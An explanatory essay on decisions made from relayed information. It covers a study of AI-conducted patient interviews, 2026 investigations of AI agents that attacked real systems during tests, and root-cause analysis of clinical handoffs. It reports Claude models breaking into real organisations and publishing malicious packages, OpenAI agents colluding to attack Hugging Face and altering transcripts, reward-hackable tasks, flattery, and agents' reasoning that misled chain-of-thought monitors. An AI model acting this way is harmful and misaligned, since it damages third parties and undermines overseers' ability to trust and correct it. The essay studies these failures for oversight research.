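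The study used 60 invented cases with known answers. Actors played the patient in each case three times: once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision in the United States. The interviewers had instructions not to give the patient a diagnosis or advice. After each interview, the interviewer wrote a note proposing a diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

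The overseeing doctor saw the note, the draft and the full transcript of the interview, but not who had conducted it. The doctor could edit the note and draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. A separate panel of doctors, who had the right answers, assessed the results.

| | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
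| Panel rated overall quality favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (scored by an AI model) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Panel found too little information to decide | 7% | 18% | 8% |

The panel also approved of the overseer's decision more often when the AI had conducted the interview (50% of cases) than when either group of clinicians had (40% and 28%). Overseers took slightly longer to review the AI's work than the clinicians', probably because the AI's notes were longer. Reviewing the AI's work still took about 40% less time than a doctor needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier, similar study.

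This study is the best evidence so far that an overseer can decide well from a relayed account. The overseers didn't know which accounts came from the AI, the panel could compare each decision with a known answer, and the AI had a large advantage in overall quality.

But the study compared three relays with one another. No group had a doctor interview the patient in the ordinary way and then decide, so the study can't show whether the relay made decisions better or worse than direct contact would have. The time saving also rests on a comparison with different doctors in another study. The clinicians had no training in interviewing without giving advice, which doctors don't normally do, and the researchers warn that the results probably underestimate the clinicians. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which also funded the study. Even with the AI's interviews,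 the panel approved of only half the decisions.

The overseers' edits added surprisingly little. Editing failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of the AI's cases and made it worse in 22%. Edits to the clinicians' diagnoses failed to help in 80% and 83% of cases. A diagnosis that is already good leaves less room for improvement, which could explain some of the gap. The panel and the overseers may also have disagreed about what belongs in a note, since neither had a real clinic's rules to follow.

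The overseers were better at removing statements that the interview didn't support. These errors were about as common in the AI's notes as in the clinicians', and Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers consistently corrected them. This is unsurprising when the transcript is next to the note, because the reader can see an unsupported statement and check it.

Anchoring could have affected these decisions, since every overseer saw the proposed diagnosis from the start. The high approval rate might reflect good notes, deference or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking half the overseers to write down their own diagnosis from the transcript before seeing the AI's.

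### Questions nobody asked

The transcript helps less with facts the interviewer never elicited. Each case came with ten "red flag" questions, which experts thought important for recognising or ruling out serious conditions. The AI covered 64% of them on average, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. A good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask all ten, so not every unasked question was a mistake, but an overseer can't get the answers to the unasked questions from the transcript.

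The overseer can use the transcript to check whether the AI asked about a symptom that the note doesn't mention. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain complaint also have chest pain, and the AI asks about it 64% of the time and always notes a "yes". If the note doesn't mention chest pain, the formula gives a probability of about 13% that the patient has it. That figure combines two cases. If the transcript shows that the AI asked and the patient said no, the probability is close to zero, assuming the patient answered correctly. If the AI never asked, the probability is still 30%, and the overseer needs to contact the patient. The study allowed overseers to request a follow-up consultation, but in later interviews they said they wanted more flexible ways to reach the patient directly.

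Vedadi and colleagues did not trace individual wrong decisions back to unasked questions, so their results can't show how much harm these omissions caused. Researchers could measure it by deleting one decisive answer from half of the transcripts and notes, then comparing the overseers' decisions. But this test would cover only facts written into the case. A real patient may have a symptom or take a medicine that the study's designers didn't anticipate. If the interviewer doesn't ask about it, neither the overseer nor a panel working from the same record would know that it was missing.

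## How AI laboratories learn what their own agents did

The overseers in Google's study had the transcript of a single interview beside the note. An AI laboratory can hold hundreds of millions of transcripts, some of them millions of words long, so its staff learn what their agents did through an information chain. The agents produce the transcripts, and a filter, such as a search for web addresses, selects some. The selected transcripts are summarised by *analysis agents*, which are AI agents that read and report on records too large for people to read. Staff read the summaries and some of the passages behind them. Outside investigators and government officials usually see only what the laboratory gives them.

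A filter selects transcripts without changing them, but nobody reads the ones it misses. An analysis agent interprets the transcripts it reads, so it can omit, distort or fabricate details. Both kinds of failure occurred in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tried to find out how their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### A false statement in the prompt

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. In a common type of test, called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of information from another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular,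 the company that provided the environment, but doesn't explain what either company had told the other. Neither company noticed the internet access until July 2026.

Three Claude models got into real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, so in four runs it attacked a real company with the same name. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

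The false statement passed from Anthropic's staff to the models and then back to the staff. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the model were connected to the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. It wrote this in its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Staff who later read the transcript saw a claim that Anthropic had put in the prompt, but the model's arguments made it look like a conclusion the model had drawn from evidence.

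Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now asks outside testers to phrase limits on a model as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the machine so that it does have access, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat any real system it finds as part of the exercise.

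### The fourth incident

Until that summer, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests finished. It began a larger review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked another company. By the next day, staff had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access.

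Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company acknowledged that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

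Anthropic's description does not make clear whether the missing transcripts were among the 141,006. If they were, the search agent failed to notice the internet access in them. If they weren't, they were missed earlier, when the agent was finding transcripts to review, and reading the chosen ones more carefully would not have helped. In either case, outsiders could not tell from the large number of runs reviewed that something was missing.

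Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that it had not fully answered his question about which periods, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth a week later.

By then Anthropic had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

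Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but a scan that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Its designers also knew what those four looked like, and a new kind of incident might leave different signs. The second stage could not find anything the first had missed. Still, the wider scan covered far more kinds of activity than the July search, so it is much better evidence that nothing comparable remains.

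### Why Anthropic withdrew its claim about belief

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In September, it withdrew the claim about Claude's belief because the claim had been "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

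The correction affects what the company should do next. If a false belief fully explains the attacks, taking the test machines offline and correcting the prompts should prevent most of them. If the models would have attacked even without that belief, their training has to change too.

One test compared how Mythos 5 judged the same evidence with and without the rest of the transcript. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

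Anthropic reads this as a sign of bias, and it may well be. But the original model had also been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The copies presumably weren't told this, since they received each result without its context. Some of the gap could therefore come from the model's trust in what its operators had told it, which would be reasonable up to a point.

A second test is harder to explain that way. Researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then let the model continue from there. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting that way because it believed everything was simulated, the second share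 should have changed noticeably.

Mythos 5's answers about its situation also depended on when and how the researchers asked. They paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of 1,881, it did so in about 15%.

The answers shifted again when the program running it compacted the agent's history into a summary. After the first compaction, acknowledgements fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, they jumped to about 40%. One guess is that the first summary dropped the model's early doubts and the second dropped some of its later reassurances. Acknowledgements of possible harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when researchers presented the question as a private note that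 the operators would not read.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. In another version of the edited transcript, researchers added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its view of the situation therefore apparently affected its behaviour somewhat. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The company now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and its behaviour as reckless.

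AI models also did much of the grading in these experiments, and staff could not check every grade, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

In July, Anthropic reported that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three incidents were too few to draw firm conclusions. When researchers later reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. The July report was accurate about what the model did, but a single run is poor evidence of what it usually does.

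A separate incident makes the original explanation look even weaker. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports on reviews that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 23 October 2026. In a July test run by the institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. When the institute later told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false statement about being offline can hardly explain its actions.

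### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

At OpenAI, investigators had to reconstruct what many agents had done together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

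OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved and what reasons they had given. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The first data OpenAI supplied were about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set filtered this way will contain few agents that knew about the attack and stayed out of it, so it is a poor guide to how many agents took part.

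After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, this time searching for any agent that interacted with the main message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack quickly joined in, which they could not have worked out from the earlier 285 transcripts.

In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at an ordinary speed would have needed more than 30 years to finish them.

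The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Many of these agents managed other agents, so a finding could pass through several agents before a person saw it. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages. For three people working over six days, that is more than 55 pages each per day. The investigators also found the reports hard to understand, and the most important findings were often not prominent. They had to select from the summaries as well as the transcripts.

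### What the analysis agents got wrong

Wijk and colleagues describe analysis agents making every kind of error found in medical summaries. One agent omitted a large amount of data from an early version of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third error was a distortion. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. As with "sodium a bit low", a reader would have learned that something had happened but not how serious it was.

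Asking for a second opinion didn't help. Another analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It argued that other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, for all the attacking agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too. But the other agents were taking part in the attack, so their approval was no defence.

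The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They worried that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. A likely reason is that a transcript contains many pages of one agent's justifications and almost nothing from the people it harmed. This could also sway a human investigator, but Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

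Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tested new automated monitors on its own incidents. These monitors read a model's chain of thought after a run has ended. They caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning, which relied on the false statement in the prompt, persuaded them that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that watched the model's behaviour live and could block its actions caught the incidents reliably.

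The investigators at OpenAI had a further reason for caution, because the model they relied on for analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

### How complete the records were

To estimate how much of the agents' activity they were seeing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it.

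The two figures differ because a transcript can be in the set without showing the agent writing a particular message. Restarts of the agents' working environments had removed some activity, and some transcripts appeared to end early. Agents had also altered about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small ways as far as the investigators could tell.

This check starts from messages chosen at random, so it doesn't depend on an analysis agent's judgement of what was important. It can still miss an agent that read the board but never wrote on it, or messages sent by another route. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same software system. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not examine it carefully.

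They also needed to know when each action happened, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They reconstructed the times of individual actions and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. The sample is small, but it came from outside the chain of analysis agents.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives is harder to check. They report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. This explanation draws heavily on the agents' chains of thought, the same kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. Anthropic could test what Mythos 5 had said by editing its transcript and rerunning the model, but the investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model in its incident.

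The investigators also disclosed other limits. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond the computing credits.

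More unusually, they admitted that they had thought about whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader of the report can't tell which passages this concern changed.

### Facts that arrive too late

Information that reaches an overseer after a decision can't help them make it. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, and the company found it in late July. The fourth went unnoticed from January until August.

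Most of the delay in the first three cases came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. The company identified them on 24 July and on 27 July informed Irregular and the affected organisations, except one that it had still not reached when it published its account. The two it had reached had not detected the activity. So for about three months after the first attack, nobody who could have acted knew about it.

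Casar cites OpenAI's own report, which acknowledges that an internal team saw agents communicating without permission in late May but that nobody reported its significance to more senior staff. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later. Among the Chicago interns, too, a fact could reach the next person without being recognised as important. An earlier warning might have led OpenAI to close the route the agents used, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

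Warnings also went unheeded in another part of Anthropic's work, the training of its models. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, including some that a model could complete by cheating. The flags reached human reviewers with the power to act on them, but Anthropic reports that the reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training for longer than they should have.

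Governments can be further from the source than either the laboratory or its outside investigators. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 of a June incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government that has not heard of an incident has no particular reason to search its own logs for it, and by the time it hears, the logs may be gone. The delay can deprive it of information that doesn't depend on the laboratory's account.

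### What outsiders can see

Officials who do hear of an incident may still receive only the laboratory's conclusions. Casar had asked Anthropic for the logs of its incidents in August and did not get them. Anthropic assured him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs.

A week later, Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and some test results. It reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three original incidents, and that a separate safeguard for autonomous agents would have blocked two of them. These results are more informative than a general assurance, but the tests were Anthropic's own, and outsiders can examine only one of the transcripts.

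Even specialists sometimes have to work from a summary alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a METR review based solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but have little chance of finding evidence it left out.

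Access has since improved. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

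METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents under a separate agreement, which gives it transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR does not appear to have published its findings by mid-November 2026. It published a report on 5 November about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that work as separate from the incident investigation.

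The November report shows that giving investigators better access doesn't necessarily give everyone else more information. METR saw sensitive internal data, but Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to rely on METR to relay what it found.

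On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

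## Finding the cause of an error that passed through several hands

An investigator who has every record still has to decide which of several failures to call the cause. Suppose the confused woman with the low sodium has a seizure at five in the morning. The nurse's log entry left out the blood result, and the doctor gave an order without asking about blood tests. The hospital had also given one nurse twelve patients for the night. Whether each of these failures counts as a cause depends on how the investigator defines "cause".

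### But-for tests, proximate causes and root causes

To apply the *but-for test*, an investigator asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular failure. If the doctor would have treated the sodium when told about it, and treatment at two o'clock would have prevented the seizure, then the nurse's omission passes the test. The doctor's failure to ask and the staffing may pass too. The test rules out irrelevant failures but often leaves several possible causes.

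NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) sorts the remaining failures by how close they are to the harm. A *proximate cause* is an event or condition that comes immediately before the outcome and directly produces it, so removing it would have prevented the outcome. A *root cause* is a factor that created or contributed to the proximate cause, and removing it would also have prevented the outcome. Root causes are often organisational, such as a budget or a training policy, and most accidents have more than one. NASA uses a separate term, *contributing factor*, for something that may have played a part but whose removal alone would not have prevented the outcome.

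In NASA's example, a blown fuse puts the lights out. Replacing the fuse brings the lights back, and repairing the short circuit stops the new fuse from blowing. But if the wire was in bad condition because nobody had budgeted for maintenance, other circuits will fail in the same way.

NASA's investigators keep asking why until they reach organisational factors, run out of data or reach a problem that NASA can't correct. The stopping point therefore depends partly on who they work for. A hospital might stop at a national shortage of nurses, while a health ministry would want to know what caused it. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, which reproduces advice from the US Department of Energy, adds that a root cause must explain the direct cause rather than repeat it. "The doctor didn't know because nobody told him" would fail that requirement.

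NASA still distinguishes proximate causes from root causes. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, complained that earlier inquiries into Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. A newer inquiry named three root causes, one of which was that NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to get the information it needed to certify the spacecraft. NASA released those findings while it was still working on the technical root cause, so investigators can identify a management failure before they know exactly why the hardware failed.

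Accident investigators use "proximate cause" to mean the last failure before the harm, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it. Lawyers use the term when deciding who is responsible. In American negligence cases, for example, a court usually applies the but-for test first, then asks separately whether the harm was a foreseeable enough result of someone's conduct to make that person liable. That conduct may have come much earlier in the chain.

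### Tracing a missing fact

NASA's method includes drawing up a timeline, listing every possible cause and striking out those that fail the but-for test. An investigator can adapt it to an information chain in four steps:

1. Establish what the source contained when the overseer decided, and which fact should have changed the decision. A blood result that came back an hour later doesn't count.
2. Reconstruct what each relay received, what it sent and to whom.
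3. Find the first point where a relay received the decisive fact but did not pass it on, or passed it on changed.
4. For each later point, ask whether a reasonable question or check would have recovered the fact.

The second step prevents a common mistake. In the invented case, the doctor saw only the program's summary, and someone who compared that summary with the chart would wrongly conclude that the program had dropped the sodium result. The log that the program received didn't mention sodium, so the result was lost between the chart and the log, and a better summarising program would have made no difference. The investigator then needs to know whether the nurse had seen the result.

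The word "reasonable" in the last step guards against hindsight. After a seizure, it is obvious that the sodium result mattered, but at two in the morning it was one of dozens of results, and no doctor can ask about all of them. Still, doctors routinely ask about recent blood tests when a patient becomes confused, so this doctor had a fair chance of learning about the sodium.

### The leg pain that never reached the surgeons

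*Fumbled Handoff* (Vidyarthi, 2004) describes a real case in which several people knew the decisive fact. A 73-year-old woman was given an epidural, a tube that delivers painkillers near the spine, before a planned operation to remove part of her bowel. Two days after the operation, her heart was beating fast despite a drug to slow it, and her left leg began to hurt.

| Days after surgery | Who was told, and what | What they did |
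|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Nurse: leg pain | Assumed the epidural was responsible and called the anaesthetists, not the surgeons |
| Day 2 | Anaesthetists: the nurse's call | Reduced the epidural |
| Day 3, morning | Surgical team: no complaints | No action on the leg |
| Day 3, evening | Intern covering for the surgical team: leg pain | Passed on no findings the next morning |
| Day 4 | Doctors on the ward, then a senior doctor: mild chest discomfort | Examined her, found nothing unusual and began tests |

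Within an hour of the senior doctor's visit, the patient's blood pressure collapsed and her heart stopped. Staff could not revive her. The post-mortem found a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

Such clots often form in a leg vein and then break loose. Pain in one leg soon after surgery is a warning sign. A fast heartbeat is also consistent with a clot, but it has many other causes after an operation. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to order a leg scan. The leg pain was the decisive fact, and the woman herself was the source of that information.

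The surgeons first missed the leg pain on day 2, because the nurse reported it, with a plausible explanation, to the team managing the epidural but not to them. Vidyarthi calls the intern's silence on the morning of day 4 perhaps the most glaring problem, and it is easier to notice because it came so close to the death. But if the hospital had improved only its interns' handoffs, a nurse could still have reported the next patient's leg pain to the wrong team.

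Staff had several chances to recover the fact. The anaesthetists could have asked whether the surgeons knew. On the morning of day 4, the surgical team could have asked the intern about calls during the night. The best chance probably came later that day, when the woman reported chest discomfort. A doctor at her bedside could have asked whether her legs hurt, without relying on a colleague's account. The published case doesn't record whether anyone did.

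It is less certain that telling the surgeons would have saved her. The nurse, the anaesthetists and the intern all heard about the leg, but the case doesn't report that any of them suspected a clot, so the surgeons might have missed it too. Drugs that prevent clots from growing can also cause bleeding, which is a serious concern days after bowel surgery. NASA has investigators call a cause "probable" when the evidence is incomplete but on balance favours it, and that seems the strongest word anyone could justify here.

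Several hours passed on day 4 between the first doctor's visit and the senior doctor's. If faster treatment in those hours would have saved her, the proximate cause of her death was a slow response to a symptom the doctors knew about, rather than the communication failure.

Vidyarthi looks for the root causes in how hospitals organise handoffs. Doctors are interrupted during handoffs and have no standard for what to include, and a covering doctor's findings don't reliably get into the chart. Handoffs had also become more frequent because American hospitals limited trainee doctors to 80 hours a week in July 2003. This last factor shows a difficulty with NASA's definition, since abolishing the limit might remove one cause of lost information but would bring back errors by exhausted doctors.

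### Where the Houston explanations were lost

The Houston phone simulation gives some idea of which kind of failure is most common, which a single death can't show. In the published totals from Joffe and colleagues' study, the 93 background cues (the findings that explained the patients' problems) fall into four groups.

| What happened to the background cue | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse didn't report it and doctor didn't ask | 59 | 63% |
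| Doctor asked but didn't get the right answer | 3 | 3% |
| Doctor heard it but didn't act on it | 16 | 17% |
| Doctor heard it and acted on it | 15 | 16% |

Success required the doctor both to hear the cue and to act on it. If h is the share of cues that doctors heard and a is the share of those that they acted on, then

success = h × a = 31/93 × 15/31 = 15/93, or 16%

If the nurses had relayed every cue and the doctors had otherwise behaved as before, h would have been 1 and success would have risen to 48%, or about 45 calls. If instead the doctors had acted on every cue they heard, but had heard no more of them, success would have been 33%, or 31 calls. These figures are consistent with Joffe and colleagues' conclusion that better communication is "necessary, but not sufficient".

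The 48% rests on the assumption that doctors would act on the missing cues as often as on those they heard. That may be optimistic, because nurses may have been more likely to mention a finding when its importance was obvious, and some doctors heard the cue only because they were alert enough to ask. How often doctors responded properly also varied widely between cases, from 30% to 88%. Even without these problems, 31 calls is a small sample, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. If it is only a third, relaying every cue would help no more than getting doctors to respond properly to every cue they already hear.

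In the 59 calls where the nurse didn't report the cue and the doctor didn't ask about it, either the nurse could have volunteered it or the doctor could have asked and received a correct answer. When either would have been enough, both failures pass the but-for test as causes of the doctor's ignorance. An investigator could truthfully write "the nurse didn't report the sodium" or "the doctor didn't ask about it", but neither failure was the sole cause.

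Asking would not always have worked. If doctors had asked in the other 59 calls too, and nurses had again correctly answered five of every eight questions, the doctors would have heard roughly 68 of the 93 cues and acted on about 33, or 35%. A doctor whose nurse has just wrongly said the patient's sodium was normal also has little reason to ask again.

The but-for test has the opposite problem when applied to treatment. With perfect relaying, doctors would still have failed to act on about 32 of the 62 cues that never reached them. In those calls, correcting either the nurse's silence or the doctor's failure to act, but not both, would still have left the patient untreated. By NASA's definitions, both failures would be only contributing factors, and neither would count as a cause. It makes more sense to treat the two failures together as the cause and plan to remedy both.

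### Does looking for a cause mean blaming someone?

Safety researchers have long objected that this kind of search tends to end with the last person who could have prevented the harm, because that person's mistake is the easiest to see. Once a report has named the intern, the hospital may not ask why it has no reliable way to get a covering doctor's findings to the surgeons. The Department of Energy's guidance warns against "simple excuses such as blaming the employee", but it also tells investigators to select one direct cause and one root cause, which encourages them to oversimplify.

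Counts of causes have the same weakness. Vidyarthi cites Australian figures that attribute 11% of preventable, permanently disabling injuries to communication problems and 6% to clinicians' lack of skill. In about a third of the Houston calls, the patient probably needed both a better report and a better response, so either label alone would have been incomplete.

The objection is about more than blame. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces it to engineers' experience with complex technology. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which parts break or people make errors. These methods worked less well once systems included software, because harm could come from how parts interacted. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system. The leg-pain case fits this view fairly well. The nurse called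 the people responsible for the epidural, the anaesthetists adjusted it, and the intern took the call, but nobody had the particular job of connecting the leg pain with the fast heartbeat.

OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. If so, checking each change separately could have failed to reveal the cause.

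Leveson and Thomas developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) from this view of safety. Analysts normally use it to find hazards before an accident happens. They start by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the conditions that could lead to them. They also decide which parts of the system they can control.

They then draw a diagram of who controls what. In the invented case, the doctor on call is a *controller*. The doctor's orders are *control actions*, reports on the patient are *feedback*, and the doctor's mental picture of the patient's condition is a *process model*. Next, analysts list control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation, including actions taken too late or not at all. One example is failing to order treatment when the sodium is 118.

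Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The report might leave out the patient's sodium level, or the doctor might hear it but still believe the patient is upset by her surroundings. The doctor might also understand the situation and make a poor decision. The analysis can show, before anyone has made a mistake, that a doctor depends on a single nurse for a vital fact.

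Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and tools that generate images from text. They found that the steps apply to AI with some changes, and wrote a guideline for using them this way. Their case studies show that analysts can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents.

Supporters of tracing the missing fact can fairly reply that a hospital has to locate the failure before it can choose a remedy. A better form for nurses won't help if the doctor hears about the sodium and ignores it, nor will training doctors to ask questions if the nurse never saw the result. Investigators can use STPA to list all these possibilities, but they need the records of the particular case to find out which of them happened. The objection is justified when an investigation stops at the person who made the mistake. Investigators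 still need to find where the fact disappeared so that they know which part of the system to examine next.

### What investigators need to keep

Investigators can find where a fact was lost only if someone has kept a record of what each relay received and sent. Hospitals seldom record nurses' phone calls. AI systems can store their inputs and outputs automatically, but the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model before anyone investigates.

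STPA depends less on such logs, but analysts need people who can explain how a system works, who has authority over it and what information those in authority receive. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met monthly for eight months with two of the people working on it. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

A hospital reviewing one harmful AI output needs a different set of records. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from deaths and complications. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for errors and near-misses involving clinical AI. After someone detects a problem, staff fill in a standard form and preserve the evidence. A panel from several professions then reviews the case, and the hospital assigns someone to make each correction and tracks whether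 it happens.

The form includes what the AI system received, what it produced, what a safe output would have been and what the clinician did next. Where possible, investigators add the model's version, the logs and the origin of the data. If the logs are missing, the review still goes ahead, but the panel records the gap and may treat it as a fault that the hospital has to correct. AI tools may help sort cases, but people make the final classification.

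One of their examples is an information chain. A patient with an incomplete medication history reported taking methotrexate every day, as written on a pill bottle from elsewhere. Patients who take this drug for arthritis normally take it once a week, and a daily dose can be fatal. The AI system accepted the bottle's instruction and based its recommendation on it. The error was already in its source, so the proposed remedies include an automatic check on how often a patient takes methotrexate and a pharmacist's review.

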